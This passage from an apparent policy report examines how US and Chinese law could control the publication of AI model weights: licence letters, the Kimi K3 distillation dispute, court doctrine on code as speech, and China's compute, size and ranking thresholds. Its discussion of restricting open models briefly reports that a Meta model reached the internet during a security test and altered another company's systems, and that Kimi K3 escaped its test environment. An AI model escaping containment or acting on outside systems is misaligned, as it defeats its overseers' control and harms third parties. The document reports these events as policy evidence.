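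The repair wouldn't have worked on published weights either. Anthropic's new classifier sits outside the model and sends blocked requests to a weaker model, so anyone running the model on their own hardware could leave the classifier out. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, publishing Fable's weights would also have come close to giving everyone the version that Anthropic had reserved for a few partners.

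A government that wants this kind of control over an open model therefore has to use it before publication. It also has less room for error, because it cannot reverse an open release that it approved by mistake. With Fable 5, Commerce could restrict the model based on disputed evidence, examine the matter and reverse its decision after 18 days.

Commerce also can do little about a developer that doesn't need its permission. In November 2026, less than five months after Lutnick was approving Mythos users from a list, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that AISI compared to Mythos 5.

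### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot had announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on July 16 and said it would release the weights on July 27. Uren reported that K3 ranked third on one index of model performance, second on another, and first on a test of front-end coding.

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to another model and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the other model's weights. Developers often do this with their own models, but Kratsios said Moonshot had used a platform designed to evade detection. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), he also accused the company of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

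Distillation probably doesn't account for most of K3's ability. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think it could explain K3's performance, even though OpenAI competes with Moonshot. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people were overstating its effect. Moonshot also had less than three weeks with Fable 5 before announcing K3, because the public could use the model only for about three days in June and then from July 1. That is long enough to collect many answers and improve a model late in its training, but hardly long enough to build one of K3's size. Moonshot could have distilled older models for much longer, though. Anthropic had previously accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

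According to Stout, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said within hours of Kratsios's statement that releasing a model openly gave nobody the right to take American intellectual property. He warned that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations.

An Entity List designation could cut Moonshot off from American chips and software, which would make its next model harder to train. It would not, as Stout points out, stop an American from downloading a model that Moonshot gives away. (Sanctions can reach further into a company's dealings, but using them against a free file raises legal problems of its own.)

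Some members of Congress focused on the alleged copying. On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill to help AI companies and security researchers share information about distillation attacks (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). A company that spotted a suspicious network of accounts could warn others. This would make covert distillation harder without restricting anyone's weights.

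Uren thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. He also cited an Axios source close to the administration who said leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

### An exemption from federal review

The chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against restrictions on open models. Nvidia had commercial reasons to object because it publishes open models and sells the chips that many people use to run them. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, partly credits this campaign for what happened next (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026).

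The administration had been working out the details of the voluntary review created by the June 2 executive order. On August 5, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the review would exempt open-weight models made by American companies. The exact scope is hard to determine because the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy thinks the exemption seems to include Chinese open models too, but Hess's report mentions only American ones.

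If Hess is right, the administration's positions on open models are fairly consistent. The administration encouraged American open models in the Action Plan and spared them from review, while threatening a Chinese company whose open model competed with American products. These positions would make sense if the main aim is to get the world to use American models. They make less sense as a safety policy, because having an American developer doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

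MacCarthy calls the review "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate has to worry about export controls or some other intervention. Since open releases are exempt, a developer could avoid that pressure by announcing one. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to escape a review, but the exemption removes a possible delay for those that already meant to publish their weights.

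### What was in force by December 2026?

Washington had produced many more threats and drafts than binding rules. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals had not become law by December 4. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a letter to one company, then withdrew it after 18 days. Because the requirement came in a letter, developers had no general rule for judging whether their own models might be next.

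The review of new models remained voluntary on paper. The BIS chip rule of November 19 rescinded the regulations that had implemented the 2025 framework and did not replace them with new controls on weights. The rule also limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, which could slow the training of their models, open or closed.

The July statements about Moonshot were threats and did not themselves restrict anything. Any action that followed did not keep Kimi K3.1 Pro off Hugging Face in November.

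### The case for restricting open models

MacCarthy agrees with Nvidia's side that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. He wants the government to test open models the way it tests closed ones, and to ban those that fail.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta, which disclosed in August that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test the new model less than the old one just because anyone will be able to download it. Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

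A common objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI demonstrated the problem by asking a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones, and nobody takes this as a reason to leave safeguards out.

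This reply is not very convincing. The developer of a closed model can cut off a suspicious customer or add a new classifier, as Anthropic did in June, but the developer of an open one can't. A better answer would be to test the open model with its safeguards removed. The government could then judge what a malicious user would actually have, which is surely what it needs to know.

MacCarthy also thinks a ban on a dangerous model would be easier to enforce than people assume. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He compares the ban to gun control and the laws against child abuse images, which some people break but which still make the banned items harder to get. The size of the strongest open models supports his argument, because few people could run a 2.8-trillion-parameter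 model without renting servers, although a foreign intelligence service has its own. He accepts that offshore users and companies are the real difficulty, and he proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as a bargaining chip.

Ball has made an economic case against open weights, which Stout describes in order to criticize it. Ball calls open weights "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress, because companies will invest less in a frontier model if a free one soon does much the same job. He also predicts that a world dominated by open weights would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

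Stout answers that Linux copied many functions of commercial operating systems and became the foundation for Android and much of the cloud industry. Companies made money from other products built around it. He also thinks Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that free models will destroy the incentive to reach it. But both can be true, because a frontier model could be very valuable for six months and still not earn back its cost before an open competitor arrives. Whether that happens depends on how much developers earn in those months, and neither argument settles it.

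### The case against

In an article published during the Kimi K3 dispute, Stout says he thinks the government was considering the wrong remedy. It complained about fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and open weights cause neither problem. He would leave it to the laboratories to stop distillation, because the company that runs an API can see new accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before any regulator can. He argues that restricting open models instead would protect those laboratories from the consequences of their own weak security.

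That is a good answer to Kratsios, but it doesn't address MacCarthy's concern. If Ball and Lambert are right that distillation doesn't explain K3, Moonshot would have had a very strong model to release even if Anthropic had blocked every fraudulent account. Better API security might delay such a model or make it somewhat weaker, but it wouldn't make the model any less dangerous once published.

Stout's second argument applies whatever the reason for the control. Export controls work best on things officials can find and count, such as the refrigeration equipment in a quantum computer. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, and an open model earns no export revenue for a government to cut off. A ban would burden American researchers and small companies while doing little to foreign laboratories, and it would give a few large American firms legal protection from their cheapest competitors.

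Those competitors meet needs that the large firms don't meet well. Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open models partly because Hugging Face relied on one to investigate its own break-in. Stout similarly argues that if billions of devices need protection from AI-assisted attacks, a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model can't be the way to provide it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser base their argument on the June shutdown. They accept that a model with Mythos's hacking ability could help a hostile group if its safeguards failed, and that an export control might be justifiable. But they think foreign governments and businesses learned from the order that American AI could disappear overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, advertising access without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these deliberate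 responses. The marketing may have been, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order, and it might well have released the model that week anyway.

An article in Just Security, published soon after Hawley introduced his bill, argues that an export control would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. According to the article, this would end open access for ordinary users, but a determined adversary could still steal the weights or get them through an intermediary. Nor would the control address misuse by Americans. The article proposes that developers assess each model's risks under independent oversight, publish the safer models, and give only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones, such as a model that could help design a biological weapon.

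That is close to what MacCarthy wants, even though his article argues for covering open models and Just Security's argues against export controls on them. Both would judge a model by what it can do and keep some weights off the internet. To enforce that, the government would need the legal power to stop an American developer from publishing a model that fails the assessment.

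## Can US law require a licence to publish weights?

The Commerce Department could probably write a rule requiring a licence to publish weights, but it would first have to amend its own regulations, and no court has decided whether publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment. Both problems depend on the rule's wording, so this section uses a simple example, the "upload rule", under which nobody may upload the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations to a public website without a licence from BIS.

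### The exclusion for published material

The upload rule would conflict with section 734.7 of the EAR. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Examples include documents in open libraries, handouts at open conferences and files on a public website. Researchers can also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal abroad, provided they intend it to be made public if the journal accepts it.

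The 2025 entry's Note 1, which exempted published weights, therefore mostly repeated section 734.7. If BIS revived the entry without the note, developers could still post covered weights online.

(The terms of a release can matter here. A developer that lets people download a model but forbids them to pass on copies may not have "published" it in this sense. A ban on military use, like the one in Meta's licence, restricts what people do with the file and not who may have it, so it is probably harmless.)

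The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can narrow the exclusion, and has done so for two kinds of file. Under paragraph (b), encryption software on the control list stays subject to the EAR after publication unless it meets extra conditions. In the late 1990s, a developer needed a licence to post such code. The conditions are now light. BIS exempts public encryption source code, subject to a notification requirement, and also exempts the compiled program if its source code qualifies. BIS's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) also exempted some compiled programs that anyone can obtain.

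The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a separate definition of "export" for encryption software. Someone who puts the software on a website that people abroad can reach has exported it, unless they take adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. BIS could use almost the same wording for weights.

Paragraph (c) keeps a posted file under the EAR if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it directly to make a firearm, frame or receiver. Articles about how guns work, and drawings that a machine can't use, can still be published freely. The rule follows a dispute that began in 2013, when the State Department made a Texas company, Defense Distributed, take its files for 3D-printed firearms offline. The department settled the company's lawsuit in 2018, and BIS added the paragraph in January 2020, when Commerce took over control of such files.

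That distinction would suit weights quite well. BIS could add a paragraph (d) for files that are ready to load and run, and leave research papers and training methods alone. It could do this quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it skip the public comment period that most federal rules require.

### How BIS could impose the requirement

Narrowing the exclusion keeps weights subject to the regulations, but BIS also needs a control that applies to them. The Commerce Control List has had no entry for weights since November 2026. The obvious option is to add one by rule, as BIS did in January 2025.

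BIS could also use a holding category called 0Y521, which Mayer Brown suggests as a way to tell the whole industry what level of capability worries the government. The category is for items that aren't yet on the list but that BIS thinks it should control, because they give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign-policy reasons. A listing normally lasts a year, and BIS can extend it. BIS has used the category for AI before, in January 2020, when it listed software that trains neural networks to pick out objects in satellite images.

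Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Officials from several departments identify these technologies through a process that includes public comment. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Commerce can then impose controls, including interim ones. BIS listed AI as a candidate technology in November 2018. Officials applying these factors to open weights in late 2026 would have to explain what an American control would achieve when Moonshot publishes models like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

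The fastest tool is an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received, which needs no public process. One letter can't create a general rule, but a handful would cover every American developer able to train a model above 10^26 operations.

None of these routes removes the published exclusion. If a letter requiring a licence arrived the day before a planned release and the company posted the weights anyway, BIS would say the company had exported them without a licence. The company would answer that posting the weights made them "published" and therefore outside the regulations. The wording of section 734.7 favours the company, since it lists internet posting as a way to publish and makes no exception for letters. Still, few executives would want to test that argument, because wilful violations carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

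### The grounds for the June letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives some idea of how broadly Commerce reads its powers. According to Mayer Brown, he cited the interim-control power in section 4817(b)(1) and also section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

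Neither ground fits the letter very well. It isn't clear that Commerce had put models like Fable 5 through the identification process that section 4817 describes. Section 744.22 covers particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to every foreign person, including Canadians, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. But the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

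The EAR's definition of technology is also a problem. Information counts as technology only if it is required for developing, producing or using something, and Lutnick did not say what Anthropic's models were required for. BIS put weights in the technology part of the control list in 2025, but nobody tested that choice in court. Mayer Brown thinks the June letter was the first time Commerce had treated a whole model as controlled technology.

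The most disputed step was treating access to a hosted model as an export, even though the weights stay on the server. BIS had advised in three opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

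The upload rule avoids this dispute. A person who downloads weights gets the file itself, and sending a controlled file abroad has always been an export. So Commerce's authority is stronger over open weights than over the hosted access it restricted in June, provided it changes section 734.7 first. It would also have to act before the upload, because controls on weights that are already public work only at particular chokepoints (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

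### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The June letter led to one lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, lost access to Fable 5 because it employs developers in Canada. It sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argues in its complaint that Commerce exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argues that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

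The case has no reported ruling. Lutnick lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that a defendant shouldn't escape judgment by stopping voluntarily when it remains free to start again.

Legion had few grounds for a challenge even before that. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. A company therefore probably has to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably. The same would be true for a developer challenging the upload rule.

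It is hard to predict how readily judges would accept a national-security explanation. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, a California judge found that the designation was retaliation for criticism and rested on no credible threat (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A month later, in September 2026, a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security concerns (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Those cases were about procurement, but they involved the same company and the same administration.

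### The emergency-powers law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. Presidents used it to keep the export regulations in force for years after an older export statute lapsed. An exemption in the act could prevent it from serving as a backup for the upload rule. A president may not use the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

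The exemption matters even if Commerce never invokes the emergency law, because the Export Control Reform Act generally stops Commerce from restricting items that the exemption protects. A developer would argue that a weights file is information in digital form. The government would reply that the statute's examples, such as publications, films, photographs and artworks, are all things for people to read, watch or look at. It could also point to an exception for certain exports controlled on national-security or nonproliferation grounds. The government probably has the better argument, but there is no precedent on weights.

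The exemption also covers imports, so it would be a serious obstacle to using sanctions to stop Americans from downloading Kimi, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to threaten to do in July.

A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs under the emergency law. Del Terzo (2026) argues in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that the decision could limit executive power well beyond trade. However, the justices disagreed about the doctrine, and the dissenters thought it did not apply to foreign affairs, according to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*.

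The upload rule should do better in court than the tariffs did, because the Export Control Reform Act is meant for licensing technology exports. The developer's best reply is that Congress considered the ENFORCE Act of 2024, which would have given Commerce explicit power over AI systems, but never passed it. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) is more pessimistic about the government's chances overall and sees only a narrow path to regulating open weights after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

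### How courts judge a licence to speak

Even if Commerce has the power to issue the upload rule, the First Amendment might forbid it. A court would first ask whether the rule restricts anything the amendment covers. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for the rule, which it nearly always has.

If the First Amendment applies, the court chooses a level of scrutiny. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that targets what something does and only incidentally restricts expression. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law may not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets the content of speech. The government must then have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, a test most laws fail.

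A requirement to get permission before speaking is also a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional because a censor can silence a speaker before anyone has judged whether the speech is harmful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

National security can overcome the presumption against blocking publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A court asked to block the release of an American model's weights would face a similar situation if people could already download a comparable Chinese model.

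### What courts have held about code

The best-known case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused permission for both the source code and his academic paper describing the method. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), a district judge ruled that the paper and the code were both speech, including the object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs.

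In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, but gave no opinion on object code. The panel held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, in part because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had too few procedural protections.

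The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although people still cite it for the idea that code is speech. The withdrawal matters for AI because many of the largest American laboratories are in California, where the opinion would have been binding precedent.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny but did not decide whether the export rules met that standard, and the case involved source code rather than model weights.

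A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit extended some protection to object code as well. The court applied intermediate scrutiny but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs. The decision binds courts in New York, where Hugging Face is based.

The most recent appeals decision is less favourable to developers. After the State Department's settlement, New Jersey ordered Defense Distributed to stop supplying its gun files to the state's residents and then made distribution a crime, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes. The company sued, and in February 2026 Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive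 purpose, use or intent.

Krause rejected the *Junger* court's comparison of code to sheet music. She reasoned that every use of a musical score is expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She said a court should consider how technical the code is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files were or how anyone used them, even after the trial judge invited it to. The panel did not decide whether gun files are speech.

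### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, but a weights file is a list of billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't understand by reading. Its main purpose is to make a computer produce outputs. He accepts that someone can learn from examining weights, but cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a new padlock doesn't become speech just because handing it over is the best way to explain it.

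On this view, the upload rule would usually face no First Amendment scrutiny. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban that stopped people from using a model might violate their rights, although most people use models through hosted services and don't need the weights. If someone posted weights to protest AI regulation, the rule would have to pass something like intermediate scrutiny.

His argument is stronger for some releases than for others. If a laboratory posts weights beside a paper so that other researchers can study how the model represents ideas, this is close to what Bernstein did with Snuffle. The researchers need software to read the weights, but astronomers also need software to read telescope data. A company that posts the same file so that businesses can run customer service on it has a much weaker claim. Under Krause's factors these could be different cases, but most big releases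 serve both purposes.

The government would also have to describe weights carefully. It would call them technology, which the regulations define as information, to bring them under the EAR, but call them part of a machine to keep them outside the First Amendment. It could try to do both by relying on decisions cited in Krause's opinion, which treat aeronautical charts as products rather than speech even though charts contain information.

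Paradis (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He separates a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data that represent an enormous body of human writing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority wrote that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis thinks developers make similar editorial judgments when they choose what goes into the training data and how much it counts. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

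He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read a model's weights, because music on a CD is speech even though nobody can read the pits that encode it.

The CD comparison fits language models poorly because a CD player reproduces the song the musician recorded, whereas a model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before, including many that its developer would reject. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that a general-purpose model's outputs don't convey a message from its makers, because it can produce arguments for almost anything. Paradis has a stronger case for a model that a developer has deliberately trained to express a particular point of view.

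If Paradis is right, the upload rule would be hard to defend in court. The government's interest in preventing biological attacks or mass hacking is surely compelling, but a threshold of 10^26 operations is a crude way to identify dangerous models. The rule would require a licence for a harmless model trained above the threshold, but not for a model like GLM-5, which probably falls well below it, however good that model became at hacking. A judge would ask why the government hadn't tested models for the abilities it fears. Paradis notes that some national-security laws have survived strict scrutiny, but those laws were more closely fitted to the harm.

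Intermediate scrutiny is the most likely standard if a court finds that weights are partly expressive. *Junger* and *Corley* both support this view, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that this standard applied when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok. Salib and his co-authors think restrictions on dangerous releases would meet this standard, since preventing a catastrophe is an important interest and the rule need not be the least restrictive one. They compare such restrictions to a ban on fires in a dry year, which incidentally stops protesters from burning effigies. They expect a court would strike down a scheme in which officials rejected every safety certification unread, or set standards nobody could meet.

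The upload rule might pass this test on its face and still fail in a particular case. Suppose BIS refuses a licence for an American model that is no more capable than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The government would have to show that its restriction would reduce the harm, which would be hard if anyone could get Moonshot's model instead.

Replacing the compute threshold with a capability test would fit the rule to the danger better, but it would create a new legal risk. Unlike a compute threshold, a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on what the model says, so a developer could argue that the government was regulating content and should face strict scrutiny. The government would answer that it was testing for a hazardous function, which is more plausible for a model that breaks into networks than for one that writes instructions.

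Civil-liberties groups have pressed the speech argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology told the government that the First Amendment might require it to tailor its policies on open models (CDT 2024). In 2026 the EFF, which represented Bernstein, applied the argument from the encryption cases to AI export controls. The EFF is right that the same concerns arise, but the cases it helped to win were about code that people wrote for each other to read.

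### A licence with safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech.

The Supreme Court described the protections that a licensing scheme for speech needs in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide quickly, and to keep a film off the screen it must go to court and prove its case. The court must also rule promptly. Later decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the speaker.

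Ordinary export licensing has few of these features. BIS generally has up to 90 days to resolve an application or send it to the president. A rejected applicant can appeal within Commerce but has little recourse in the courts, and the government doesn't have to prove to a judge that the export would be dangerous. The *Bernstein* panel objected to an earlier version of the same system on similar grounds. Lutnick's treatment of Anthropic, which had no published criteria, was even further from what *Freedman* requires.

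To add the safeguards to the upload rule, BIS would have to publish a list of the model abilities that justify refusing a licence, and test each model within, say, 30 days. To stop a release, it would have to take its evidence to a judge, in a closed hearing where necessary. Congress would probably have to restore the court review that the Export Control Reform Act removed. The government would lose some speed and discretion, but the rule would be much easier to defend if a court later decided that weights are speech.

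A missed deadline is a greater risk with weights than it was with films. If Maryland's censors missed one, a cinema could show the film, but they might still stop it later. If BIS missed one, the weights of a dangerous model could become public permanently. *Freedman* allows a short restraint while a court decides, and a licensing law could require the developer to wait for that ruling. But the law couldn't let BIS delay indefinitely, as an agency afraid of an irreversible mistake would be tempted to do.

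### What courts have not decided

No court has ruled on whether model weights are speech, whether Commerce can require a licence to publish them, or whether using a hosted model from abroad is an export. *Legion* may end without a ruling on the last question.

It is also unclear who could bring a First Amendment challenge to the upload rule over a Chinese model. Moonshot could not, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans do have a right to receive foreign publications, which the Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a law that held back communist propaganda in the mail. Hugging Face or an American user might invoke that right, but a judge would first have to decide whether it covers a file that most recipients run without reading.

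The Supreme Court may soon address how far the First Amendment protects computer code. In August 2026, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked it to review the Third Circuit's decision and decide whether the First Amendment covers all "communicative computer code" or only code with further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey initially waived its right to respond, but the Court told it to respond by October 26 (Edwards, 2026), which means that at least one justice was interested in the petition.

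No decision has been reported yet on whether the Court will take the case. If it does, it might decide only the petition's other question, whether the lawsuit belonged in New Jersey or Texas. Even after a broad ruling for Defense Distributed, AI developers would still have to prove that a file of 2.8 trillion numbers is communicative.

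## What do China's export rules ask of a developer that publishes weights?

Chinese export law applies directly to Moonshot, which builds its models in China and gives the weights away. American law has little power over it. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese developers have had to register with the government before exporting the most advanced AI models. A draft published the same day would go further and require a licence, although officials would grant it automatically for open releases.

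### How the Chinese catalogue works

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology maintain the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which they have revised many times since 2001. Its legal basis is Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's answers to reporters' questions about a draft revision.

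Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list, and exporting one on the restricted list requires a licence. An item's code ends in J if it is prohibited (*jinzhi*) and X if it is restricted (*xianzhi*). Companies can export technologies that aren't in the catalogue without a licence, though they normally have to register the contract.

China's regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer from inside the country to outside it, through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Selling a patent counts, and so does licensing one or teaching a foreign company a secret process. Because the definition depends on crossing the border, a laboratory in Beijing could apparently let a foreign engineer in its own office work on a restricted model without a licence, which American deemed-export rules might not allow. (China has a separate law for military and dual-use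 items, and that one does cover transfers to foreigners inside the country.)

To get an ordinary licence, a company applies to the commerce department of its province, which has 30 working days to review the application with the local science authorities. If they approve, the company receives a letter of intent, and it may not start serious negotiations with the foreign buyer before then. The company then submits the signed contract, and officials have another 15 working days to grant the licence. The contract takes effect on the day the licence is granted.

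This procedure suits a factory that wants to sell a battery process to a customer in Hungary. It makes no sense for a public upload, which has no buyer to negotiate with and no contract to submit. The penalties fit badly too, since the regulations set the fine for unlicensed exports at one to five times the illegal income, and a free download has none. (Serious cases can be crimes, so a developer couldn't treat the fine as its only risk.)

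The catalogue became well known abroad in August 2020. Two weeks after President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries restricted exports of technology for recommending content to individual users. The restriction did not name TikTok, but it covered the app's algorithm, so ByteDance now needed Chinese permission to hand the algorithm to an American buyer. ByteDance promised to comply.

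The 2020 entry described a type of algorithm and set no minimum quality or size. For AI models, the ministries have now proposed thresholds.

### What the ministries announced in October 2026

On 16 October the two ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Fourteen of the 40 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The public could comment until 15 November.

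The proposed listings don't bind anyone until the ministries publish a final catalogue and bring it into force. But the same announcement created a temporary duty to register exports of the 40 technologies, which runs from the day the announcement was published until the revised catalogue takes effect. So a developer that published a very large model in late October had to register it, but didn't yet need a licence.

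China had not published a final catalogue by 28 October, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. It is unclear whether the ministries have changed the draft since comments closed.

### Which models would be restricted

The entry for large models, item 266504X, has three alternative tests. As Token Runner sets them out, a model would be restricted if any one of these is true:

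- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a globally leading level, which a note in the annex defines as the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute test uses the same number as the American framework of 2025, but the size test will probably catch more Chinese models. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 5%, or 100 billion, are active for any one token. Assume again that its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

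6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

That is less than a fifth of the compute threshold, yet the model would be restricted because of its size. The model would need about 556 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations on the same number of tokens.

The size test is also much easier to check, because officials don't need the developer's figure for training tokens. But parameter count is a rather poor guide to what a model can do. A weak model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence, and a developer could avoid the size test by keeping its model to 1.9 trillion.

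The ranking test covers that gap. It would also catch a model that improved greatly after its main training, as GLM-5.3 did, without gaining parameters or using enough compute to reach 10^26 operations. The American entry, ECCN 4E091, had no similar test, so a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations fell outside it.

The ranking test is relative, so a model it covers can later fall outside it. Suppose a Chinese model ranks eighth in the world in October and its developer keeps the weights private. By March, four better models have appeared and it ranks twelfth. If it is also below the compute and size thresholds, the developer can then publish it, or sell a copy abroad, without a licence. The American framework's moving cutoff also freed weaker models over time, but it depended on the best published model. The Chinese test also counts closed models, so a new one from OpenAI could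 push a Chinese model out of the top ten.

"Top ten" is hard to apply because public rankings often disagree, as they did over Kimi K3. A ranking may also list several versions of one company's model. If each version takes a place, a handful of American companies could fill most of the top ten and leave many good Chinese models unrestricted.

### Data, agents and hacking tools

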